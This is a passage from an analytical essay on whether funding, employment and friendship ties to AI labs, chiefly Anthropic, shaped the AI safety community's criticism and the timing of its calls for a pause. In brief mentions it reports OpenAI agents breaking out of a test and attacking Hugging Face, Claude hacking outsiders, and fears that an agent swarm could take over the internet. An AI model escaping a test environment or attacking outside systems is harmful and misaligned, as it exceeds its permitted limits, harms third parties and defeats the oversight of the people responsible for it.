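| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | The new policy is better, but staff oversold the old one | Employee |
| David Dalrymple, known as davidad | Anthropic is "doing good here" | Best known for a research programme funded by the UK government |

The table partly supports the worry about access. Painter and Thomas, whose work depended most directly on Anthropic, were fairly mild. Painter described the revision as evidence that "society is not prepared," a gentle description of a company abandoning its central safety promise. But he also warned that without clear thresholds, danger might build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

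However, METR helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and in its original outline it already suggested an exception for when reckless rivals pushed ahead. Painter may simply have been consistent with that position. METR also arguably had more reason than most to be angry, since Anthropic was giving up on something METR had helped invent.

Financial ties don't predict the critics' views nearly as well. Tegmark, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Habryka all have some connection to people who invested in Anthropic, and all three were harsh. Dalrymple, whose best-known work was government-funded, was the most favourable of the nine, though that funding doesn't rule out other ties. He thought a multilateral slowdown was no longer plausible and that racing had become the right move. That disagreement about strategy would explain his view of the revision even if he had no ties to Anthropic.

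The harshest critics also held their opinions before the revision. Yudkowsky said he had never had any faith in the policy. Rob Bensinger, his longtime colleague at MIRI, said he might have predicted the labs' behaviour better if he had assumed that their staff, like Sam Bankman-Fried's circle, were prone to rationalizing broken promises. People with such views are unlikely to work closely with a lab, so the difference between them and METR may reflect who seeks access more than the effect of having it.

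The comparison is also harder because Tegmark wrote a joke on social media, while Williams and Freund wrote a long analysis. Their overall verdict is mild, but they warned that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and gave other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought that Anthropic's own logic meant it should push harder for regulation, and that for now it would be "grading its own homework." Someone who read only their conclusion would rate them as friendlier to Anthropic than someone who read only their list of concerns.

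Williams and Freund said they became more positive after engaging more closely with the policy. They explained that they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and that they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. These are respectable reasons, though a suspicious reader could think they had talked themselves into a comfortable view.

Like the GovAI researchers, Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he was much angrier. He said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they had gained social acceptance by saying so. He wanted them to be held accountable for that. Judging by his account, he differed from the GovAI researchers mainly in how much weight he gave to the broken promise.

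Thomas, the Anthropic employee, conceded a lot of this. He said that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much firmer than they turned out to be, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was one of those who had acted poorly. This is a more direct admission of fault than most outsiders with weaker ties asked for. He also urged people to read the new policy and complain about its details, and said he could name three significant flaws himself.

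In a long online discussion of the revision, a commenter was astonished that people had written "walls of text" without mentioning the financial interests of Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had led the rewriting and is married to Anthropic's president. The commenter attributed the omission to a local norm of discussing arguments rather than the people who make them. That norm is good for most purposes, but it makes a community slower to discuss conflicts of interest than other subjects, even when nobody is afraid to raise them.

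### Is the community softer on Anthropic than on OpenAI?

If ties to Anthropic protect it from criticism, the safety community should criticize it less than OpenAI when both do the same thing. For years, the community seemed to do so. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely avoided the public rebukes that departing researchers had often aimed at OpenAI. But OpenAI may simply have given people more to complain about.

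A closer comparison is possible because OpenAI and Anthropic both had secret agreements that forbade former staff to criticize them. OpenAI's caused an uproar, while Anthropic's became public two months later and attracted much less attention. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, claims that the company backed down only after people condemned OpenAI for a similar practice.

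OpenAI's case was worse than Anthropic's because OpenAI had put people's shares at risk. And members of the community did press Anthropic. In the discussion recorded in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic said it wasn't claiming that it had never offered such an agreement. A participant objected that this didn't answer the question and asked again. If anything, some of the people closest to the company were best placed to press it, because they knew former employees who had signed.

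By 2026 some people thought the community was biased in the opposite direction. A reader of Mowshowitz's article was distressed that it punished Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than it punished OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety." OpenAI had added its own exception to its safety framework in April 2025, which said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Comparing the responses to that change and to Anthropic's would be a fairer test than counting complaints about each company.

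The MisAnthropic Statement acknowledges in its introduction that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but it targets Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company." That is a reason to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, but not to think it more dangerous than OpenAI. People also tend to be angrier when a friend lets them down than when a stranger does, so close ties can lead to harsher criticism once the relationship sours. This is roughly what happened in the autumn of 2026.

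Critics may also concentrate on Anthropic because it responds. In October Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, published a list of nine complaints about the company. They included its enormous deals for computing power, the February revision, and a letter telling Congress that a misconfiguration was the main cause of incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Dario Amodei wrote a long reply defending most of the record, but he accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better. He also said something would be wrong if a company of its size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day."

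Welcoming criticism in public is easy, and Amodei's reply doesn't show how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who signed a hostile statement. But the reply is some evidence against the idea that the company punishes anyone who speaks up. It also gives advocates a selfish reason to criticize Anthropic rather than OpenAI, because getting a reply from the chief executive looks like progress.

### Harsh critics with ties and mild ones without

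Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so few people have a closer tie to the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned with that warning, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. This is about as damaging as anything in the MisAnthropic Statement. A junior researcher at a small nonprofit may not feel equally free to criticize. A senior scientist whom Anthropic would struggle to replace can be frank at less risk, while the nonprofit's director may worry about funding next year's salaries.

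Hubinger had also strongly defended the old policy. After a critic said it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, he replied that the critic obviously hadn't read it. After the revision, he maintained that he had only meant the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. So he dismissed one criticism of Anthropic and endorsed a much more serious one, both while working there. Either statement alone would give the wrong idea of how his job affects what he says.

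Several signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement have received money connected to Anthropic's investors. Holly Elmore's PauseAI US has received support from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Mark Nitzberg runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy helped to launch in 2016, before Anthropic existed. These examples are weak evidence that funding ties don't soften criticism. Tallinn wants AI development to slow down, so Elmore was hardly defying him by signing, and Nitzberg's center had little to lose over a grant that old.

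Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had more at stake. His company was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating its models when he signed, so he risked a possible business relationship. But he also has commercial reasons to resent Anthropic, because Hugging Face makes its money from openly shared models and Anthropic keeps its own models closed.

Most of the people with a clear view of Anthropic have several ties that could influence them in different directions. If someone divided them into "tied" and "untied" groups and counted the harsh remarks in each, the result would mostly depend on what counted as a tie. For instance, groups with ties include some of Anthropic's fiercest critics if Tallinn's money counts, but look much milder if only access and employment do.

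### A study that could settle it

A better study would start from the labs' actions rather than from memorable quotations. Researchers could pick twenty events since 2023, including Anthropic's revision, OpenAI's 2025 exception, and the incidents in which each company's models attacked outsiders. For each event, they would collect everything that sixty safety groups published about it within two months and record which groups published nothing, since a group with something to lose may prefer silence to mild criticism.

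They would then remove the names of the speaker and the lab and give the statements to coders who don't know what the study is for. The coders might score each statement from 0 for no criticism to 4 for a demand that the company stop. At least two coders should score each statement, with separate scores for its overall verdict and its most serious charge, because of cases like the GovAI analysis. Identifying terms would also have to be replaced, so "Responsible Scaling Policy" would become "the company's safety policy," but a few statements would be recognizable anyway.

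Groups with lab ties should be compared with independent groups that have the same mission. PauseAI exists to object to what the labs do and METR to measure it, so any difference in how much they criticize the labs would mostly reflect their different jobs. But nearly every evaluator of frontier models needs some access to a lab, so there may be too few independent evaluators to make a good comparison group. That would make it more important to follow the same organization over time.

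Suppose an evaluator gains access to Anthropic, and its average score for criticism of the company then falls from 2.4 to 1.8. Over the same years, the average for similar groups without access falls from 2.5 to 2.3, perhaps because Anthropic's behaviour improved. The evaluator's score fell by 0.4 more than theirs, and the access might account for that difference. The researchers should then check the evaluator's criticism of OpenAI. If that softened as much, and the evaluator had no new tie to OpenAI, the evaluator has probably become less critical in general.

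This still wouldn't prove that access caused the change, because a group may seek access when it has already started to view a lab more favorably. Researchers would need ties that began or ended for reasons unrelated to the group's views of the lab. Good Ventures' withdrawals of funding in 2024 are good candidates, since they seem unrelated to what the groups had said about Anthropic. If the money had been limiting those groups' criticism, they should have become more critical of Anthropic than similar groups that kept their grants. Yudkowsky is unlikely to show this effect because he was denouncing the labs well before MIRI's category lost its funding, but less famous grantees might.

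Hendrycks's claim needs a simpler test. Someone trusted by both sides could anonymously survey the staff of safety organizations, asking whether they agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement, whether anyone had asked them to sign it, and why they did or didn't. The answer options should include disliking the wording, because offering fear as the only reason would exaggerate how many people didn't sign out of fear.

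Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared nonprofits' comments on regulations before and after corporate gifts. It isn't clear whether anyone has done a similar study of AI safety groups, but theirs is a good model for one. To measure the effect of Anthropic's wealth, a research team should collect a first round of the groups' statements before the spring of 2027, when most of the company's staff will be able to start giving their shares away.

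## Whether lab ties delayed support for a pause or slowdown

A pause in AI development would cost a lab money, so it is harder for a lab to accept than harsh criticism. If ties to the labs have softened what the safety community says, the effect should show in when its members began to call for a pause and how much they asked for. In 2022 hardly any of them publicly called for one. By September 2026 even Anthropic's chief executive wanted the industry to slow down, though not to stop. Critics such as Holly Elmore think the community held back in the meantime to protect its access to the labs and keep the labs' respect.

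### Why people avoided the idea before 2023

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, spent months of 2022 discussing with people worried about AI why they weren't trying to slow it down. That December, she wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people she knew usually dismissed the idea with little thought. This puzzled her because the same community had spent about fifteen years trying to design a superintelligence of perfect goodness without finding that too ambitious. She warned that she knew only her own part of the community, and she had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research.

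Some of the reasons she collected came from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, and others from conversation:

- Campaigning would mostly slow down the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would get there first.
- Coordinating the whole world is too hard.
- The people building AI are good friends of the safety community, and their friendship helps to ensure that labs take safety seriously.
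- Safety people who work on making AI more capable learn useful skills and can push their companies toward caution.
- Safety research works best just before dangerous systems arrive, so it is better to get close quickly and then stop.
- Advanced AI would reduce other threats to humanity.
- Regulators don't understand AI well enough to regulate it.

The arguments about friendship and jobs depend on ties to the labs. The friendship argument is the best direct evidence that such ties delayed support for a slowdown, because people openly gave it as a reason for holding back. They saw staying on good terms with the labs as a way to make AI safer, not as a bias, and they may have been right.

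Someone with no ties to a lab could believe the other arguments, for example that an American slowdown would help China. Grace also described motives that people might be less proud of, such as wanting AI to arrive in time to extend their own lives, not wanting to sound like Luddites, and feeling uncomfortable about obstructing other people's work. She thought there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She did not list money as a motive, but people seldom volunteer that one.

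Grace argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, and hardly anyone tries to clone humans. These examples show that restraint has precedents, but they are less useful for predicting whether governments could restrain AI, since neither technology had several rich companies and two superpowers racing to build it.

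Grace was one of the first people to break the taboo against calling for a slowdown, and her organization, AI Impacts, had received grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the labs. A member of the community who had reacted hesitantly to an early draft later recalled that many people changed their strategy around the time she published. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to Grace.

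### The letters of 2023

The first big public call for a pause came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, but the leading labs carried on.

The institute had several ties to the labs. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic two years earlier, signed the letter, as did another co-founder, Victoria Krakovna, who worked at DeepMind. Elon Musk, an early donor to the institute, signed while he was setting up xAI. He had a selfish reason to want OpenAI to stop at GPT-4, because a new rival would lose little from a six-month pause and could use the time to catch up.

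A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in *Time* that six months was far too short and that the world should halt large training runs indefinitely.

In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the call for a pause. Their support made it much harder for politicians to dismiss the danger as science fiction, and they probably would not have signed a demand for a pause. But the statement did not commit them to any action, and it gave the public evidence that the labs and the safety community agreed about the danger without mentioning that some of the community thought the labs should stop.

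That autumn, the evaluator now called METR was promoting responsible scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Under these policies, a lab would pause only if its safeguards fell behind its models. Leahy and Gabe, who ran an AI start-up called Conjecture, replied that many people in the community privately thought progress should stop but publicly supported these policies instead. By their account, people feared that making an extreme demand would lose them influence over more modest ones, and some also wanted to keep their ties to the labs so they could pressure them. Leahy and Gabe called this lying and said it had done real damage, because people had often told them that most of the safety community disagreed with a stop.

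Readers objected that a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly ask for $15. One asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or the labs really believed that all progress should stop, and worried that the accusation would make honest disagreement look like dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe named no one who had admitted to hiding such a view. They singled out Paul Christiano for his silence, but he wrote that same week that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk more than company policies could. He also thought it would be very hard to achieve and have major downsides.

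MIRI reorganized after Yudkowsky had spoken out. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had shifted its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) was warning that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international suspension of frontier research.

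### From a call for courage to a call for pacing

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, blamed cowardice for the continuing silence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by MIRI in 2025, he described a dinner where he urged people to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also reported that five of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached strongly praised their forthcoming book on AI and extinction.

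Soares thought people in Washington were ashamed of how strange their beliefs sounded. He didn't mention money or friendship, though he had no reason to spare the labs. One reader, who had at times been more cautious than they later wished, said other people's advice to be careful had contributed significantly. This could plausibly explain silence among people who have never worked with a lab, though another reader doubted the effect was large.

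In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Some lab employees signed it, but the heads of the leading labs did not. Three months later, Amodei (2026) complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded "extreme actions" without enough evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause.

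*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 28 that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement eventually gathered 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

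On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. As Stanciuc explains, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak to withstand commercial pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

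Coxon quit two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, so he gave up money to say what he thought. His case can't show how many colleagues share his view and are waiting for their shares to vest. But Coxon himself said they stay because of the AI race, which would keep some of them at work even if they had no shares.

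The following weekend Amodei himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer and that progress had become drastically faster. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He proposed embedding evaluators in every lab, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and speed limits, and eventually negotiating with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training." Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei had already signed the employees' statement in July.

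Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Anthropic's chief executive asked everyone to slow down, the company was leading the race and was about to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed could preserve that lead. But Karpf also reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the request. Rivals would be unlikely to welcome a plan they expected to keep them permanently behind, unless they thought it would never restrict anyone.

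Nathan Calvin's October list of complaints about Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, included several activities that are hard to reconcile with a slowdown, such as designing its own chips and using huge amounts of computing power to speed up AI research. Calvin also quoted the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei answered that the chips and computing were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. Their earlier start does not explain why a company that wants to go slower should continue them all. Amodei followed up in November with proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

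More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing that month, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Nolan reported that Coxon was among them.

### The dates compared with the ties

The table lists the main organizations by when they or their leaders first supported some kind of slowdown. The Center for AI Safety comes last because its 2023 statement did not ask for one.

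| Organization | Ties to labs | First support for slowing AI | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy grants | December 2022, tentatively | People had dismissed the idea too quickly |
| Future of Life Institute | Co-founders had invested in Anthropic or worked at DeepMind | March 2023 | Labs were racing to build systems nobody could control |
| MIRI | Past Open Philanthropy grants | Yudkowsky in March 2023, the institute's main focus by early 2024 | Alignment research was too slow |
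| PauseAI | Its US group has support from Tallinn's fund | Spring 2023, when it started | Nobody knows how to build safe superintelligence |
| METR | Needs access to labs | September 2023, only if safeguards fell behind | A middle ground could win wide support |
| Anthropic | Is a lab | September 2023 for itself under certain conditions, September 2026 for the industry | AI was speeding up its own development |
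| Anthropic | Is a lab | September 2023 for itself under certain conditions, September 2026 for the industry | AI was speeding up its own development |
| Center for AI Safety | Past Open Philanthropy grants, adviser to xAI | November 2026, when it condemned the race to self-improving AI | Anthropic's conduct was reckless |

Lab ties do not reliably predict which organizations were first to support a pause or slowdown. The Future of Life Institute was among the first, although one of its founders was an Anthropic investor. MIRI is the strongest counterexample to the idea that money explains the delay. It had warned about superintelligence for about two decades, distrusted the labs and had no business with them to protect, yet it also waited until 2023 to call for a halt. It had taken grants from Open Philanthropy, but these can hardly have kept Yudkowsky quiet, because he fiercely criticized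 the labs while MIRI was receiving them.

Most of these groups moved toward supporting a pause or slowdown within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Their friendships and funding didn't change much in that year, but the technology and public interest in it did. That fits MIRI's explanation that an international agreement had started to look less hopeless.

However, ties are better at predicting how much people asked for. METR and Anthropic wanted labs to pause under certain conditions, employees asked only for the means to slow down in their 2026 statement, and Amodei ruled out a halt, while MIRI and PauseAI want a halt. The Future of Life Institute is again an exception, since it asked for an immediate pause and later for a ban on superintelligence. The pattern would also appear if people who believe in working with the labs tend to seek jobs and partnerships with them. METR, for example,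 was already working with labs because it thought good evaluations could make their decisions safer.

Some people opposed a pause because they sincerely believed it would backfire. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post by the researcher Nora Belrose, set off a long argument in September 2023. One common worry was that progress would catch up once a pause ended. Suppose a law froze the size of training runs for two years, while better chips and methods quadrupled the training that the same budget could buy each year. When the law lapsed, companies could jump straight to models trained with sixteen times as much effective computing power, without learning anything from the sizes in between. One critic replied that the post attacked a straw man, because hardly anyone wanted a short pause for its own sake, and that a pause was useful only if governments used it to set up lasting rules.

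This worry counts against a brief or partial pause much more than against a global one that also covers chips. Christiano and Karnofsky both treated the two differently, which suggests they were reasoning about the policy and not just looking for an excuse. But Christiano was a trustee overseeing Anthropic at the time, so his agreement with Karnofsky does not show what someone without lab ties would have concluded.

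Michael Dickens, a private donor who reviews AI safety charities, wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that he didn't expect a campaign for a pause to succeed. He supported one anyway because he thought that alignment research and weaker regulation would probably fail too, and that a pause campaign had slightly better odds than people assume. His favourites included MIRI, PauseAI US and ControlAI, the only political advocacy group on his list that called for a pause.

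Two people can agree that a pause is unlikely and still disagree about whether to campaign for it, because they rate the alternatives differently. Lab ties could do the most harm here without anyone being dishonest. Someone whose friends do alignment research at Anthropic hears about every promising result and is likely to rate alignment research more highly as an alternative than Dickens does, though they might also know more about it.

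### Karnofsky's hypothetical pause

Holden Karnofsky often cites his support for a pause as evidence that his marriage to Anthropic's president has not compromised his independence. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he disclosed the marriage in the second sentence. He estimated a 10 to 90 percent chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, if AI arrived soon on its current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. The pause would cover larger general models, the most powerful chips and the discovery of better training methods, and could last for decades with occasional small steps forward.

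Such a pause would have badly hurt the value of Anthropic's shares, and his wife owned a lot of them, so it would be odd for him to publish the idea to protect her company. But he risked little by describing a pause that he thought nobody was about to impose. His statement is therefore good evidence of what he believed and much weaker evidence of how his marriage affected what he did about it.

Karnofsky thought a US law capping training runs at the level of the best existing models would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even without an international agreement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and it did nothing about chips or methods. He had little confidence in either judgement. He preferred responsible scaling policies because people who doubted the danger could still agree that a lab should pause under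 certain conditions, and he hoped that governments would then impose stricter rules.

Karnofsky also wrote in a footnote that "at least someone" should be campaigning for a pause, partly to learn whether the public would support one. That same year, according to Elmore, Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons for not exploring the idea. No public record shows whether Karnofsky had any part in that decision. But a reader told him at the time that he had great influence over where hundreds of millions of dollars went and should use it. For someone in his position, funding a small experiment would have been a much better test of sincerity than describing an ideal world.

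Another reader asked how far his conflict of interest through marriage explained why he favoured company policies over a pause. Nobody can tell from the essay, because someone without that conflict could reasonably make the same argument about building a broad coalition. The argument looks weaker now, though, because the best-known of these policies lost its commitment to pause in February 2026, in a revision that he led. He could fairly reply that slowing down under certain conditions has far more support among lab leaders than it did in 2023, and that the policies helped make the idea respectable.

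### What earlier advocacy could have changed

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of AI. He calls today's models a "gold mine" by comparison and believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

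Karnofsky, Amodei's brother-in-law, had written the opposite in 2023. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and gave this as one of his reasons for wanting a pause. Amodei is surely right that the models of 2026 are more informative, but his argument covers only research on the models themselves. Karnofsky also wanted time to protect models from theft, which he expected to take years. Amodei now says that slowing down would give society more time to decide how to use AI, and lawmakers could have used that time in 2023 too.

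Timing matters more if the public will tolerate only one pause. A two-year halt that began in 2023 would have ended before AI was doing much of its own research, and if nothing terrible had happened, voters might have refused another. Karnofsky worried that people would decide pause advocates had "cried wolf." On this view, the community was right to wait, even if some members had bad reasons for doing so.

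The fate of California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, suggests that a pause had little chance of becoming law then. Soares says the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it, and the governor still vetoed it. A friend of his who had helped draft the bill concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares, who had advised the drafters to talk about extinction and demand stronger rules, drew the opposite lesson. He argued that politicians had treated the bill as an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports.

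He admitted that each of them had read the same events as support for what they already thought. His friend later found the endorsements of his book surprising, but pointed out that the plain speaking of 2025 might not have worked in 2023. By 2025, politicians had seen two more years of AI progress. Nobody can know whether a braver safety community would have secured a pause in 2023, so the claim that lab ties prevented one remains speculative.

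Politicians often need voters behind them before they can act. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with it but could do nothing without public support. Building that support takes years, and PauseAI says it has run on about $600,000 since 2023, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025 alone. Ten times as much money might have built a much larger movement by the time Coxon resigned, or it might have paid for poorly attended protests. Dickens reviewed the research on protests and became fairly confident that large peaceful ones help, but he found no good evidence about small ones.

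The community could also have done more to prepare for a slowdown without demanding one immediately. Governments would need ways to check that a rival country had really stopped, for example by tracking the chips used for large training runs. Researchers supported by Open Philanthropy studied this from early on, so people close to the labs did not neglect it entirely. But in July 2026 lab employees warned that the world still lacked the tools to slow frontier AI development. If those tools take three years to develop, a determined campaign starting with the letters of 2023 could have had them ready by that date, even if no one was yet willing to use them.

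## How the ties are used to discredit safety advocates

A safety advocate's tie to a lab can make their warnings less convincing even if it hasn't influenced their views. Most people can't assess the evidence about AI risk themselves, so they look at who is speaking, and a warning from someone with links to an AI company is easy to dismiss. Critics can call it marketing, because describing AI as dangerous also makes it sound powerful. They can also call it a bid for rules that the company can afford and its competitors can't, which is what people usually mean when they accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made both accusations in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, though he said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction.

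The capture argument depends on fixed costs. Anthropic expects to spend at least $200 million a year on Accenture's evaluation of its models. A law requiring every developer to spend that much would cost Anthropic about 0.6 percent of its annualized revenue as of early 2026, but it would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 40 percent. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting smaller companies, as California did in 2025 when it limited the heaviest duties in its AI safety law to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

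### The autumn 2026 accusations

Kevin Bass made the most elaborate version of the argument on September 14, 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Bass claimed that the company had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off." He described a loop:

1. Anthropic's share price rises, which makes Good Ventures richer.
2. Good Ventures and related funders pay for evaluators such as METR and for journalism programmes such as the Tarbell Center.
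3. The journalists frighten the public, which demands more evaluation and regulation.
4. The evaluators, who depend on Anthropic's shares, protect the company, and its share price rises again.

On this account, the alarm gets louder as Anthropic gets richer, whatever the facts about AI are. Bass called for Congress to investigate.

Bass called his work an audit of Anthropic's finances, but the money he traces belongs to a foundation whose donors invested in the company. He is right that AI safety depends heavily on one fortune, and may be right that much of that fortune is in Anthropic stock, but he is wrong that METR is on the company's payroll. He also wrote that Tarbell "publishes" alarming articles in *The Verge*, *Science* and *Time*. Tarbell supports journalists, but the editors of those publications decide what to print, though its support could still affect which subjects get covered.

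Bass's theory also contradicts itself. He argued that METR can't afford to disrupt Anthropic's growth, but also that Anthropic may create hysteria until American AI slows down and China wins. That slowdown would lower the value of the shares that supposedly pay for everything. Bass could answer that the rules would slow Anthropic's rivals more, but he didn't explain how.

A week later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI evaluators to the experts who had advised social media companies on disinformation. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's account without banning it, and who later advised an OpenAI grant programme. Advising OpenAI doesn't connect him to METR or Anthropic. The article also objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, which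 gets more than half its funding from the US government. Neither fact bears on whether METR's measurements are accurate, and government money would make METR less dependent on Anthropic's fortunes.

The foundation's worry about free speech is more serious, because people who decide which models count as "safe" could influence what those models tell hundreds of millions of users. That is a good reason to limit evaluators to questions like those METR mostly studies now, such as whether a model can escape human control.

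In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative *Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills on July 23, and lab employees published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28. Wang traced the two nonprofits that helped with the statement, Guidelight and Encode, to effective altruist organizations and donors.

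Many of these connections are probably real, and the statement openly named both nonprofits. But several of Wang's details are wrong or misleading:

- Wang counted 1,300 signatures on the day of publication, when the statement had 1,134.
- The employees' statement did not ask the government to slow AI research down.
- Wang wrote that both congressmen had accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, so such totals combine gifts from employees and from committees they fund.
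- Wang linked Guidelight's Page Hedley to Sam Bankman-Fried through Longview, which had received $17.9 million from an FTX fund. FTX collapsed in 2022, and Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025.

Obernolte's bill, the FRONTIER Act, didn't call for a slowdown either. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described it as a federal version of existing state laws that require safety plans, model reports and incident reports. Wang called the July text an amended version, so a draft already existed before the incident that was supposedly the bill's pretext.

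Wang shows that people with shared beliefs worked together, as they do on most open letters. Showing deception would require evidence that the organizers hid something important or that the employees didn't mean what they signed. Guidelight's other co-founder, Steven Adler, would also be an unlikely agent for Anthropic because he has openly criticized the labs.

The accusation also came from outside the political right. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher trying to build human-level AI, argued that Coxon was sincere but had feared advanced AI long before he worked at a lab. Goertzel cited a report that Good Ventures gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022, but called the exact figure "online gossip." If Coxon did hold these views for years, his resignation is weaker evidence about what he saw inside Anthropic than many people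 assumed. Holding those views earlier doesn't make his reasons wrong, and he still gave up valuable shares to state them.

### Who spread the attacks

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, examined the online reaction to Coxon for the newsletter Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts pushing the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. These included calling effective altruism a doomer cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticizing METR. All nine were circulating before Coxon resigned and spiked immediately afterwards.

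Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that oppose AI regulation. Johnston concluded that the attackers' accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." He acknowledged that many well-funded groups spread warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. He also found prolific attackers with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think fear of AI is hype.

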